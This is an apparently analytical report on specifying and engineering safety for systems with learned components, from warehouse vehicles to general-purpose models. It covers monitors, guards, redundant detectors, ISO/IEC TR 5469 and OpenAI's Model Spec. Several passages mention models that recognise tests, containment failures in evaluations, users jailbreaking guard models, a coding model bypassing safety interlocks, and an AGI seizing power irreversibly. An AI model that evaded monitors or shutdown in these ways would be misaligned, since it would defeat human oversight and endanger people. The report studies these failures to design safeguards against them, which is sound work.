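In HSE's study of 34 control-system incidents, 44% were caused by inadequate specification, more than by problems at any other stage. Even if the incidents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The incidents are also old, since according to HSE's *Out of control* (2003) the analysis is unchanged from the 1995 edition, although HSE considers the findings still valid. The study is good evidence that inadequate specification is a common cause of accidents, but it can't show how common specification mistakes are in systems with learned components.

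IPESearch's article describes the 44% as "incorrect equipment specified for the application", which misleadingly suggests a purchasing problem. *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, better illustrates the finding with a factory that had a low-pressure alarm on the water supply it used for firefighting. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm didn't sound. The alarm measured pressure correctly, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

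Aviation provides newer evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, summarise how engineers develop critical systems such as flight controls in eight steps. Applied to the warehouse vehicle, they are:

1. Environment: the engineers describe the building, the people in it and the ways the camera can fail.
2. System requirements: they state that the vehicle must carry pallets along the route.
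3. Hazard analysis: they look for circumstances in which this could harm someone.
4. Safety requirements: they write the constraints and failure rates in the table above.
5. Requirements validation: they check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including new ones that the protection creates, such as a load that topples when the vehicle brakes.
6. System specification: they describe how the camera, network, controller and brakes will work together.
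7. Implementation and verification: they build the vehicle and show that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Assurance case: they argue from the evidence that all this justifies putting the vehicle into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure in verification, although the industry verifies software mainly through code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. They trace all the failures to requirements validation, often combined with mistakes in the four steps before it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The developers had not dealt with how likely that sensor was to develop a fault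 or how dangerous a fault would be.

This record comes from an industry that verifies its software slowly and at great expense, so it shows which mistakes remain after that effort, not that verification is easy for everyone. With a learned component, the system specification and verification become difficult too. With general-purpose models, the first five steps also become difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby, who call these foundation models, think application developers have to carry out those steps.

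Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar criticism of "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that aims to prove quantitative safety guarantees. It combines a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier, which match steps 1, 4 and 7. It omits or only implies hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone steps. A proof that MCAS met its requirements, for example, would not have prevented either crash, because the requirements themselves were flawed.

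### Stating where the system will work

The conditions in the warehouse table are a short operational design domain. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example. It describes the method behind BMW's first system that drives a car in motorway traffic jams without the driver having to watch the road. In the paper's simplified example, the system follows the car ahead on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day or night and in tunnels, if the doors are closed and everyone is wearing a seat belt. It asks the driver to take over in rain, before roadworks or an exit, and when the jam clears. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the car stops in its lane.

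The rules for leaving the domain matter as much as the domain itself. A car can detect rain and a warehouse vehicle can measure the light, but no sensor on the vehicle can detect that a visitor is wearing a costume that was not in the network's training data. The company has to enforce the limit on clothing in another way, for example by giving every visitor a tested vest at the door.

BMW's method also requires a target for risk. A common choice is that the system must injure people less often than human drivers do in the same conditions. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The engineers then divide the permitted risk among dangerous situations. For a sudden event, such as another car cutting in, the allowed probability that the system fails to react is:

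allowed failure probability = injury budget ÷ (rate of the situation × chance of a collision × chance of an injury)

Suppose a car cuts in dangerously once in 10 hours, failing to react causes a collision half the time, and one collision in 100 causes a severe injury. If this situation is allotted one thirtieth of the total allowed rate of severe injuries, its share is 5 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. The system may then fail to react to at most one such car in 100,000, since 5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.00001.

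Werling and colleagues say that changing the product, for instance by narrowing its domain, usually reduces risk more than any other measure. But it can also make the safety target stricter. If people rarely crash in slow traffic on dry roads, a system that works only there has to crash even less often.

A requirement for a learned component must also allow for some mistakes. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. No current perception system can do this every time, so enough testing will always reveal a failure. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, developers are expected to resolve every error they find, which works for ordinary code but not for perception. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the risk target for the whole car into component targets, but Werling and colleagues find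 it vague on how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the component targets have already been set.

### From missed signs to missed images

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through such a breakdown for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network checks camera images for no-entry signs, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft approaches one. The safety assessment allows the network and its supporting software to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

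The network examines 12 images during the time available for a warning. The software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so a failure requires seven or more misses. If the misses were independent and each had probability p, the chance of failure would be:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires the network to miss at most one image in 10, which would lead to about one missed sign in 20,000.

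A network that is right about only 90% of images could therefore be good enough, but only if its mistakes are scattered. Three imaginary networks illustrate the problem:

| Network | Images missed | Pattern of misses | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Independent of one another | About 1 in 20,000 |
| B | 10% | Every image of one sign in 10, no images of the others | 1 in 10 |
| C | 50% | Every second image of every sign | None |

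Networks A and B have the same image-level accuracy, but B misses about 2,000 times as many signs. Network C is the safest despite having the lowest accuracy. The relevant measure is the share of encounters in which the system fails. An encounter is one approach to one sign or, in the warehouse, one person entering the vehicle's route.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements, which developers then have to verify with realistic image sequences. Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction. This is true of the full set, which includes the limit on missed signs, but a developer who checked only the per-image limit would accept network B. Pai also leaves false detections for later work and says the requirements are too optimistic until they account for these. The warehouse specification also needs a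 limit on false stops.

A network's mistakes are systematic, so how often they occur depends on the environment. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ (1 if the response to x is wrong, otherwise 0) × P(x)

Suppose the warehouse network misses one in 100,000 people wearing yellow vests and one in 50 wearing cold-store suits. If 2% of the people who enter the route wear suits, its overall miss rate is about 0.0004, well within its limit of 0.001. If the company expands the cold store and the share rises to 5%, the miss rate exceeds the limit, although nobody has changed the network.

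An operational design domain should therefore state which conditions can occur and how common each one is. The average miss rate can still be acceptable when the rate for some workers is dangerous. A worker in a suit faces a miss rate of one in 50 whatever their colleagues wear, so the company should also set a limit for each kind of clothing.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

The warehouse engineers can write all this down because they know the building, the people and the safe state. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do the same for a general-purpose model. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, called the wholesale rejection of safety practices from other fields one of the dumbest mistakes that otherwise very smart people had made. In 2022 he asked for a specification of hundreds of pages, with specific behaviours and acceptable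 error tolerances for various application areas.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) replies to Achiam. Byrnes, an alignment researcher, used to be a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's corona. The designers of such a sensor know what it must measure, how often, and how much noise is acceptable.

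Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with the abilities of a highly capable person, whose owner wants it to make $250 billion as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An AI founder would likewise be valuable because it would do things that nobody had thought of.

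This is a convincing objection to a list of correct actions, but investors don't give human founders such a list either. They rely on laws, audits and a board that has to approve large deals. Those limits work because people can follow what a founder is doing and step in. Byrnes expects AGIs to make decisions too quickly and in too many places for people to do that. His objection is therefore strongest against an AI with almost unlimited autonomy, which a company can decide not to grant.

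Byrnes still regards the established practices of rigorous engineering as the minimum AI developers need to have any chance of success. The spacecraft's sensor had to work the first time it entered the corona, and an AGI likewise has to behave well the first time it gets a chance to seize power irreversibly. He suggests that the specification would probably have to describe the AI's motives or disposition, but admits that he doesn't know how to write one.

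#### Specifying only what must not happen

One way to write safety requirements for learned behaviour is to specify forbidden outcomes. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes starting with the law, and another suggests using Leveson's methods, including STPA, to identify unwanted outcomes and the states that could lead to them. For example, if the unwanted outcome is lightning striking a machine, engineers can try to prevent the machine from being outdoors in a thunderstorm.

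Byrnes had anticipated a version of this answer. If a capable AI follows the letter of a list of prohibitions, he argues, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, the list could be just "Don't do bad things". In either case, nobody knows how to build an AI that obeys reliably.

The first half of the argument applies to rules that an AI has to interpret, but some prohibitions don't depend on its interpretation. For example, a separate device can cut the motor's power whenever someone opens a gate onto the route, whatever the network or any other software outputs. This works for states that a simple device can detect, like an open gate or a thunderstorm, but no comparable sensor can detect that an AI company founder is about to gain irreversible power.

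In the second half, Byrnes underestimates how useful a longer list is. "Don't do bad things" doesn't settle whether a model should reveal a patient's diagnosis to a worried relative, and two well-meaning people might disagree about it. A tester also can't count violations until someone has defined them. But Byrnes is right that a longer list won't make a model obey. Of the eight steps, a detailed list helps with the safety requirements but doesn't solve verification.

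#### Specifying only narrow tasks

Another commenter would start with small tasks, such as making a single response from a language model withstand certain attacks 99.99% of the time. The commenter argues that vehicle engineering makes cars safer even though it doesn't solve every problem that traffic causes.

Byrnes compares this to engineering a car to run at under 10 km/h on a dry, warm indoor track. The car might be 99.99% reliable there but fail almost every time at high speed in cold rain. He calls the difference between the test environment and the real one a distribution shift, and argues that engineers can predict how a system will behave after such a shift only if they understand the system deeply. He thinks language models can be reliable in a specific situation but aren't robust, because nobody has yet made one that users can't jailbreak, meaning trick into ignoring its rules.

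But a narrow domain is a legitimate basis for a safety requirement as long as something keeps the system inside it. The warehouse vehicle practically is a car on a dry indoor track, and BMW's example system hands over to the driver when it rains. Byrnes's underlying concern is that companies have an enormous financial incentive to build AI that can run businesses for years without supervision. Requirements for narrow products can still be useful, but they can't remove that incentive, which is a reason to doubt that companies will keep their systems within narrow domains.

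#### Testing in small steps

Byrnes also considers the hope that AI will improve gradually, so that developers can find and correct mistakes while the stakes are low. He compares this to checking whether a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere by testing one with a tenth of the yield, then one with a fifth. Each successful test would be little evidence that the full-sized weapon was safe.

The comparison fits a failure that gives no warning below a certain threshold, but many failures do give warning. Engineers can load a bridge gradually and compare how far it bends with their calculations. The containment failures in cyber evaluations suggest that at least some forms of losing control also appear on a small scale first. Developers should take such warnings seriously, although the absence of warnings proves little if models can recognise tests.

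### OpenAI's Model Spec as a safety specification

One commenter says that AI companies already write large specifications for how their models should respond to requests for medical advice or help with biological weapons. The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026.

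The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the model's work within both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Users can override some principles but not others. The absolute prohibitions, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls "red-line principles", include bans on helping with severe harms such as acts of violence. According to Mowshowitz's comparison of the two versions, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), these prohibitions are unchanged.

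Some of the new text in OpenAI's Model Spec resembles safety requirements. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should make errors and risks visible, must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, and must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action. A safety engineer would recognise these as constraints on behaviour. The chain of command also settles conflicts that don't arise in a specification for a single brake.

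The principles, however, lack most of the answers given in the warehouse table. They have no time limits, even for shutdown, and no acceptable failure rate. They also have no operational design domain, because they apply to OpenAI's models in ChatGPT and in whatever developers build with them. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", but readers can't tell from this whether a model breaks a given principle once in 100 opportunities or once in a million.

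The revision also moves away from the kind of document Achiam wanted. OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Models should now follow the letter and spirit of instructions and ask when the intention is unclear. This is closer to the specification of an AI's disposition that Byrnes thinks would be necessary. Relying on judgement may well produce better behaviour than a longer list of rules, but it is harder to test because assessors have to agree on what good judgement would have been.

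Examples could help them agree. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in a hard case. They are like tests of the warehouse vehicle with a person 20 metres away in bright light. He also regrets that the list of risks no longer separates misaligned goals from errors in execution. The two need different remedies. Controlling side effects also became a principle that users can override. Mowshowitz isn't sure that this makes a practical difference, but a side effect may harm people other than the users who accepted it.

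A company that uses a model for a known purpose can supply the missing numbers itself. For the coding model, they are already in the risk register. To calculate how often the model may bypass a safety interlock, the company divides its tolerance by the number of programs a year and by the shares of faulty programs that get past the checker, get past customers' tests and then injure someone. The limit is 0.1 ÷ (200,000 × 0.015 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.0067 of programs, or about one in 150.

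A limit on how often a model may bypass interlocks specifies a behaviour and an error tolerance for one application, as Achiam proposed. Setting this limit requires knowing how much people use the model, what safeguards surround it and how a mistake could injure someone. The original developer can't know these things for every customer, but it can publish how often the model bypasses interlocks in a described set of tests. Each customer can then compare that rate with its own limit and check whether the tests resemble the programs it needs.

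## Choosing where the learned component sits and what guards it

A safety requirements specification does not determine which component has to meet it. The warehouse company could rely on a neural network to detect people and trigger the brakes. It could also let a network choose the vehicle's speed while a laser scanner and a short conventional program stop the vehicle in front of any obstacle. A mistake by the network can kill someone in the first design but mostly causes delays in the second.

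Some engineers would remove the learned component. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Chambers, 2025) calls this the most effective strategy for functions that need SIL 4 or ASIL D, the highest grades in their standards. Chambers, who has worked on safety-critical systems for 50 years, was replying to Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. Kindermann thinks people would now ask him why he risked using AI, but one day he may have to explain why he didn't use it when it would have prevented an accident.

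Chambers is right about the blade machine, where a switch is enough. His advice is harder to follow for tasks that no conventional sensor can do, such as telling a person from a pallet.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024 to help developers use AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The report contains advice but no requirements. Its example of a classification scheme has two scales, and one of them, the usage level, describes the role of the AI:

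| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, for example in diagnosis |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that can't make decisions automatically |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
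| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have separated the two |

The other scale, which the draft third edition of IEC 61508 has adopted, has three technology classes. Existing standards can handle class I, class II needs extra requirements and methods, and class III has no known adequate methods.

One component can contain technology of several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code and belong to class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III. Engineers can turn a learned result into class I technology by extracting a rule from a trained model, verifying the rule and programming it conventionally.

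A developer's options depend on both level and class. Existing standards are enough for class I at every level, and for all three classes at level D. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs extra requirements, which the developer has to derive from existing standards and the methods in the report. The report offers no approach for class III at those levels, because nobody knew a suitable set of properties and methods when it was published. The AI may keep learning after it enters service only at level D.

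Four examples show how this works:

| Example | Level | Class | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula with two constants, fitted to brake tests, calculates the stopping distance and triggers the brakes | A1 | I | Existing standards apply |
| A neural network detects people and triggers the brakes | A1 | II if the developer can identify adequate methods, otherwise III | Extra requirements, or no accepted route |
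| A language model writes the braking program | B1 | III | No accepted route for relying on the model, but engineers can review and test the program as if a person had written it |
| A language model summarises delivery reports on a separate computer | D | III | Existing standards apply, and engineers must show that the separation works |

The language model is class III in both of its rows, but only one row leaves the developer without a route. Moving a component to a less critical position is often easier than improving its class. If a laser scanner and conventional program take over the braking, the neural network can drop from level A1 to level C. The network might then only slow the vehicle early when it detects someone, which would reduce how often the scanner has to trigger the brakes.

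### Objections to the scheme

In KAN's article, Steimers and Bömer, researchers at Germany's occupational safety institute, criticised both scales when the report was still a draft. They object that the usage levels don't reflect the actual risk of the application. A network that prevents bruises and one that prevents explosions are both at level A1. The safety integrity level already expresses that difference, so an engineer who uses it alongside the usage level loses little. But the classification table doesn't connect the two, and someone who reads only the table could demand the same evidence for both networks.

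Their objection to the technology classes is more serious. A class depends on whether functional safety standards can handle the technology, not on the technology's own features. Yet the report exists because those standards don't deal with AI. A network's class could therefore change when a committee publishes a new method, even if the network stays the same. Two assessors who know different methods could also classify the same network differently.

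Steimers and Bömer would rather start from the report's chapter on the properties of AI systems, such as how transparent they are and how complex their surroundings are. A note in the published version calls these factors highly relevant to the classification but doesn't explain how they should change the result.

Ladkin criticises how the report describes the structure of an AI system. The text he quotes divides the system into a model, which represents knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is supposed to resemble an ordinary software library, so that engineers can check it by existing methods.

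His counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s NASA modified an F-15 fighter so that its pilot could fly it normally even without some of its control surfaces. In this kind of system, a neural network receives the same sensor data as the conventional controller and modifies the commands to the actuators. Ladkin finds that the adaptive controller doesn't match the report's "algorithm" in several ways:

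- It issues commands, not predictions.
- It contains the learned network, so it isn't conventional software.
- It embodies the knowledge of what the aircraft should do, which the report assigns to the model.
- It directly affects safety, because a wrong command can cause harm.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition is worded differently from the text Ladkin quotes. It distinguishes a model, such as an artificial neural network, from the parameters that training produces. A flight controller trained entirely on the ground fits this description fairly well. But some adaptive controllers keep learning in flight, and at level A1 the classification table allows only offline learning. For those controllers, Ladkin's conclusion that the report doesn't adequately address adaptive control still holds.

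Ladkin proposes describing learned models by three properties instead. A model is precise if the questions it answers have definite answers in the real world, and vague if they don't. It is accurate if its answers agree with reality, and traceable if it can justify them with a chain of reasoning. A network that sorts medical scans into normal and abnormal is vague, because "normal" has no sharp boundary, but it can still be accurate. Engineers would then find out which questions the rest of the system relies on and whether the model answers those accurately. This would meet part of Steimers and Bömer's objection, because the properties belong to the technology, not the standards.

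### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. All three parts cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop and verify safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series applies to all types of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from DIN, the German standards body, adds that engineers should use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product.

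The series was still unfinished in mid-2026. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, according to the Serbian standards body ISS's entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), which announced a webinar on 30 June by a voting member of the working group, described the specification as a draft whose content might change.

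The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on the delayed TS 22440 for class II. Until TS 22440 is published, a developer who puts a neural network into a safety function has to propose the extra requirements and persuade an assessor that they are sufficient.

### A conventional backup

TR 5469 recommends an architecture that can tolerate failures of the AI over efforts to improve the AI alone. It describes three such architectures, which engineers can combine. One adds a conventional backup:

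1. The learned component controls the equipment or reports what it detects.
2. A monitor looks for signs that the component is failing.
3. When the monitor finds one, a switch transfers control to a backup that engineers have designed without AI.
4. The backup runs the equipment in a simpler way or brings it to a safe state, for example by cutting the power.

The monitor is the difficult part. It can check whether inputs differ from the training data, but simple limits on properties such as brightness and contrast rarely reveal gaps in that data. An image of a worker in a cold-store suit has normal brightness and contrast even if the network has never processed such a suit. The monitor can also use the network's confidence, but networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Alternatively, it can check the outputs against a rule.

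Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor of this last kind on a network that detects pedestrians for a simulated car. Their rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one, glare from a low sun made the network miss a pedestrian in 12 images in a row. The monitor caught this because a pedestrian the network had been tracking vanished without leaving the area.

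In the other two cases, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the rule and propose adding that the network must never classify a pedestrian as a statue. But checking that rule requires knowing the object is a pedestrian. The simulator has this information, whereas a monitor in a real car would need another way to recognise people. The count of 29 also favours the monitor, because Yang and Wang measured the network's failures against the same rule the monitor enforced.

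A monitor that compares a network's outputs over time can therefore catch the network losing track of a person, but not failing to detect them in the first place. The network might never detect the worker in the cold-store suit, so the monitor would need a different source of information, such as a laser scanner that detects any object.

The backup also needs enough time. If the monitor takes an extra second to confirm a failure, the warehouse vehicle travels another 2 metres at full speed, which is more than its 1 metre of spare distance.

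### A guard that limits the permitted actions

A guard doesn't have to determine whether the learned component is failing. It calculates which actions are safe at the moment and blocks or changes all others. Suppose a learned planner chooses the warehouse vehicle's speed, and a laser scanner measures the clear distance ahead. The guard permits a speed only if the vehicle could still stop with 1 metre to spare:

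0.5 × v + v² ÷ 2 + 1 ≤ d

Here v is the speed in metres per second and d is the clear distance in metres. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts and the second is the braking distance, both calculated as in the specification.

| Clear distance ahead | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 4 metres | 2 metres a second |
| 2 metres | 1 metre a second |
| 1 metre | 0 |

If the planner chooses 2 metres a second with an obstacle 2 metres ahead, the guard reduces the speed to 1 metre a second. It does this whether or not the obstacle is a person, and regardless of why the planner chose that speed. An engineer can check the guard's formula by hand and test it with a tape measure.

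The limit has to take effect before the vehicle reaches a dangerous state. A vehicle travelling at 2 metres a second can't stop within 2 metres, whatever the guard commands. TR 5469 therefore recommends methods from control theory for equipment that responds slowly. Engineers calculate the set of states from which the equipment can stay safe even under the worst permitted command, and the guard keeps the equipment within that set. The formula works only for obstacles the scanner detects from far enough away, so the warehouse still needs the barriers at the ends of its racks.

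A guard can also be too strict. A fixed limit of 1 metre per second would be easier to verify, but the vehicle would drive at that limit almost everywhere, and the company would gain little from a learned planner.

With this guard, the scanner, the conventional program and the brakes must meet the required PFD of 0.002, and the planner moves to level C. The planner's quality still matters, because if it drives towards obstacles every day, the guard has to act every day, and engineers must rate the guard on the scale for frequent demands.

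A guard also has to stay switched on. Ladkin reports that the Uber car in the Tempe accident had an automatic braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which Uber had disabled in favour of its own. Uber's system didn't brake until a fraction of a second before the collision, though this doesn't prove that Volvo's would have saved the woman who died.

### The safety envelope for Hitachi's robots

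The research institute Fraunhofer IKS built a combination of such measures for the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. The institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that must move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who enters the shared workspace in various ways. The arm's motion planner learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which does not guarantee that its movements are safe.

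The researchers started from a list of general AI risk factors and followed ISO 31000 to work out how each could affect the robot. They then chose measures to reduce those risks while the robot is running. The institute groups these measures as self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking. Together they form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the planner. The envelope implements the architectural measures in TR 5469 and is meant to turn an unreliable AI function into a reliable subsystem.

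The team tested the envelope in 10,000 simulated scenarios and recorded how often the robot avoided harm and how often it also completed its task. Each safety measure made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any single one, which suggests that they deal with different risks. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

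The project is good evidence that several imperfect measures can complement one another, and that engineers should measure lost work as well as safety. But the published description doesn't give the rates, so a reader can't compare the result with a SIL. The simulated worker also moved only in ways the researchers had programmed.

### Redundant detectors and shared misses

When engineers have neither a conventional backup nor a formula for safe actions, Egawa and Mariani recommend redundancy, in which several learned components do the same task and a voter combines their outputs. In the warehouse vehicle, two networks could check for people, and the voter could apply the brakes if either detects someone.

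Suppose each network misses 2% of people. If the misses are independent, the probability that both networks miss the same person is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, well below the braking function's limit of 0.002.

Now suppose that a tenth of each network's misses have a cause that affects both, such as clothing that neither has been trained on. These shared misses have a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The other misses remain independent, so the total is:

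0.002 + (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.002 + 0.000324 ≈ 0.0023

The pair now fails the requirement, although nine tenths of the misses are still independent. To reach 0.002, the networks could share no more than about 8% of their misses. Because the controller and brakes can fail too, the specification limits the probability of a detection failure to 0.001, which lowers the maximum shared portion to about 3%.

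Adding a third network hardly helps, because it doesn't remove the misses that all the networks share. A voting rule that misses fewer people also causes more false stops. The table assumes that all the networks share a tenth of each network's misses, and that each network falsely reports a person in 1% of checks, independently of the others.

| The vehicle stops if a person is reported by | People missed, if all misses are independent | People missed, if a tenth are shared | False stops |
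|---|---|---|---|
| The only network | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.0004 | 0.0023 | 2% |
| Both of two | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.000008 | 0.0020 | 3% |
| At least two of three | 0.0012 | 0.0030 | 0.03% |

Even the rule that stops when any one of three networks detects someone comes out slightly above 0.002. A majority vote removes most false stops, but it also means not stopping when only one network correctly detects someone.

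Engineers therefore need to make the networks fail for different reasons. TR 5469 lists ways to do so, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI. Each measure deals with only some causes. Running the networks on different computers protects against hardware faults, but both networks will still miss the cold-store suit if neither dataset contains it. A heat-sensing camera would help with workers in dim light, but an insulated suit may hide much of the wearer's heat, so the two sensors could both miss the same worker for different physical reasons.

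The report suggests using verification and simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure. Simulation can reveal such causes but can't rule them out, because the engineers who overlooked the suit when collecting the data will probably leave it out of the simulation too.

A more direct check is to show both networks the same people and count how many they both miss. Out of 10,000 people, independent networks would both miss about four, while networks that share a tenth of their misses would both miss about 23. That difference is large enough to notice, provided the people in the test resemble those in the warehouse.

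### When a guard works

The speed guard works well for two reasons. Checking a speed is much easier than planning a route, so a short formula can supervise a complicated network. The vehicle also has a safe state, because it can stop almost anywhere without hurting anyone.

Many machines meet only one of these conditions. Engineers can easily check whether an aircraft is flying too slowly, but they can't make it safe in mid-air by switching off the engines. The aircraft needs a backup that can fly and land it, which is far more complicated than a brake. A human supervisor doesn't always solve the problem either. In an example from TR 5469, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, can't understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

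General-purpose models often meet neither condition. Some of their outputs are easy to check. The coding model's checker, for example, can search a program for a bypassed interlock without being able to write the program. But a guard would need about as much medical knowledge as the model to check whether the model's recommended treatment is right for a patient. TR 5469 acknowledges that a technical supervisor may not be feasible for highly complex decisions or for systems that have learned new behaviour.

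The safe state is just as uncertain. Refusing to answer is safe when someone asks how to make a weapon, but can be dangerous when someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack. An AI agent may also do harm by stopping halfway through a long task. If it is moving a company's payroll to a new system, an interruption could leave some employees in both systems and others in neither.

Companies can use a second language model as the guard, since it can check outputs that no formula covers. But this is redundancy between learned components, so the calculation for shared misses applies. Two models trained on similar text may miss the same failures, and users trying to get around the guard will search for requests that defeat both. The proportion of misses they share may then be far higher than in a test with ordinary requests.

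A better approach is to arrange the task so that both conditions hold. The payroll agent could work on a copy of the data while the old system stays in use. A conventional program would compare each employee's pay in the two systems, and the company would switch over only after someone had explained every difference. If anything went wrong before then, the company would keep the old system. This works because the company can check the result against a known one before anyone depends on it. A doctor who asks a model about an unfamiliar illness has no known answer to check against, and the patient may not be able to wait for one.

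## Controlling errors in data, training and later updates

A guard limits the harm a network's mistakes can do, but engineers still have to keep mistakes out of the guard's program, the training data and every later update. For conventional software they follow IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard that covers systematic failures in software.

### The technique tables

Part 3 contains tables of techniques for each stage of software development. Depending on the SIL, a technique is highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or given no recommendation either way. In the text published by the Estonian standards body EVS (2010), the techniques are "graded against the required systematic capability", so a developer who wants to claim systematic capability 2 for a program works from the SIL 2 column.

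An assessors' guide, The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), explains how the expectations rise. For the software safety requirements they look like this:

| Level | How developers write the requirements | How strictly they check the result |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 and 2 | Structured, consistent language may be enough | Judgement, with few objective criteria |
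| SIL 3 | Semi-formal methods such as diagrams with fixed meanings, specification software, and traceability in both directions | Objective criteria, such as the share of a checklist covered |
| SIL 4 | Formal (mathematical) methods | The strictest method available, such as proof |

Traceability means being able to follow each requirement forward to the design, the code and a test, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing in both directions reveals untested requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

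Developers may replace a listed technique if they can convince the assessor that the alternative suits the SIL. *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation by an engineer at the certifier UL Solutions, criticizes the lists for including overlapping techniques and not showing which combination would be enough to justify safety. The same slides include a completed table in which the developers justify their compiler by calling it "highly regarded in the industry", so a completed table can be weak evidence even for ordinary software.

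### Tools and versions

Software tools can introduce mistakes too, so Part 3 sorts the tools into three classes. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the finished program. Class T2 tools, such as test software, can fail to reveal a mistake but can't create one. Class T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that ends up in the program or its data. The developer needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its documentation and must qualify each new version of a tool.

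The definition of T3 includes data, so it arguably covers image-labelling software, the software that trains the network, and any simulator that generates training examples. Suppose the image-loading library swaps red and blue during both training and testing, but the vehicle's own software doesn't. The network passes its tests and then receives differently coloured images in the warehouse.

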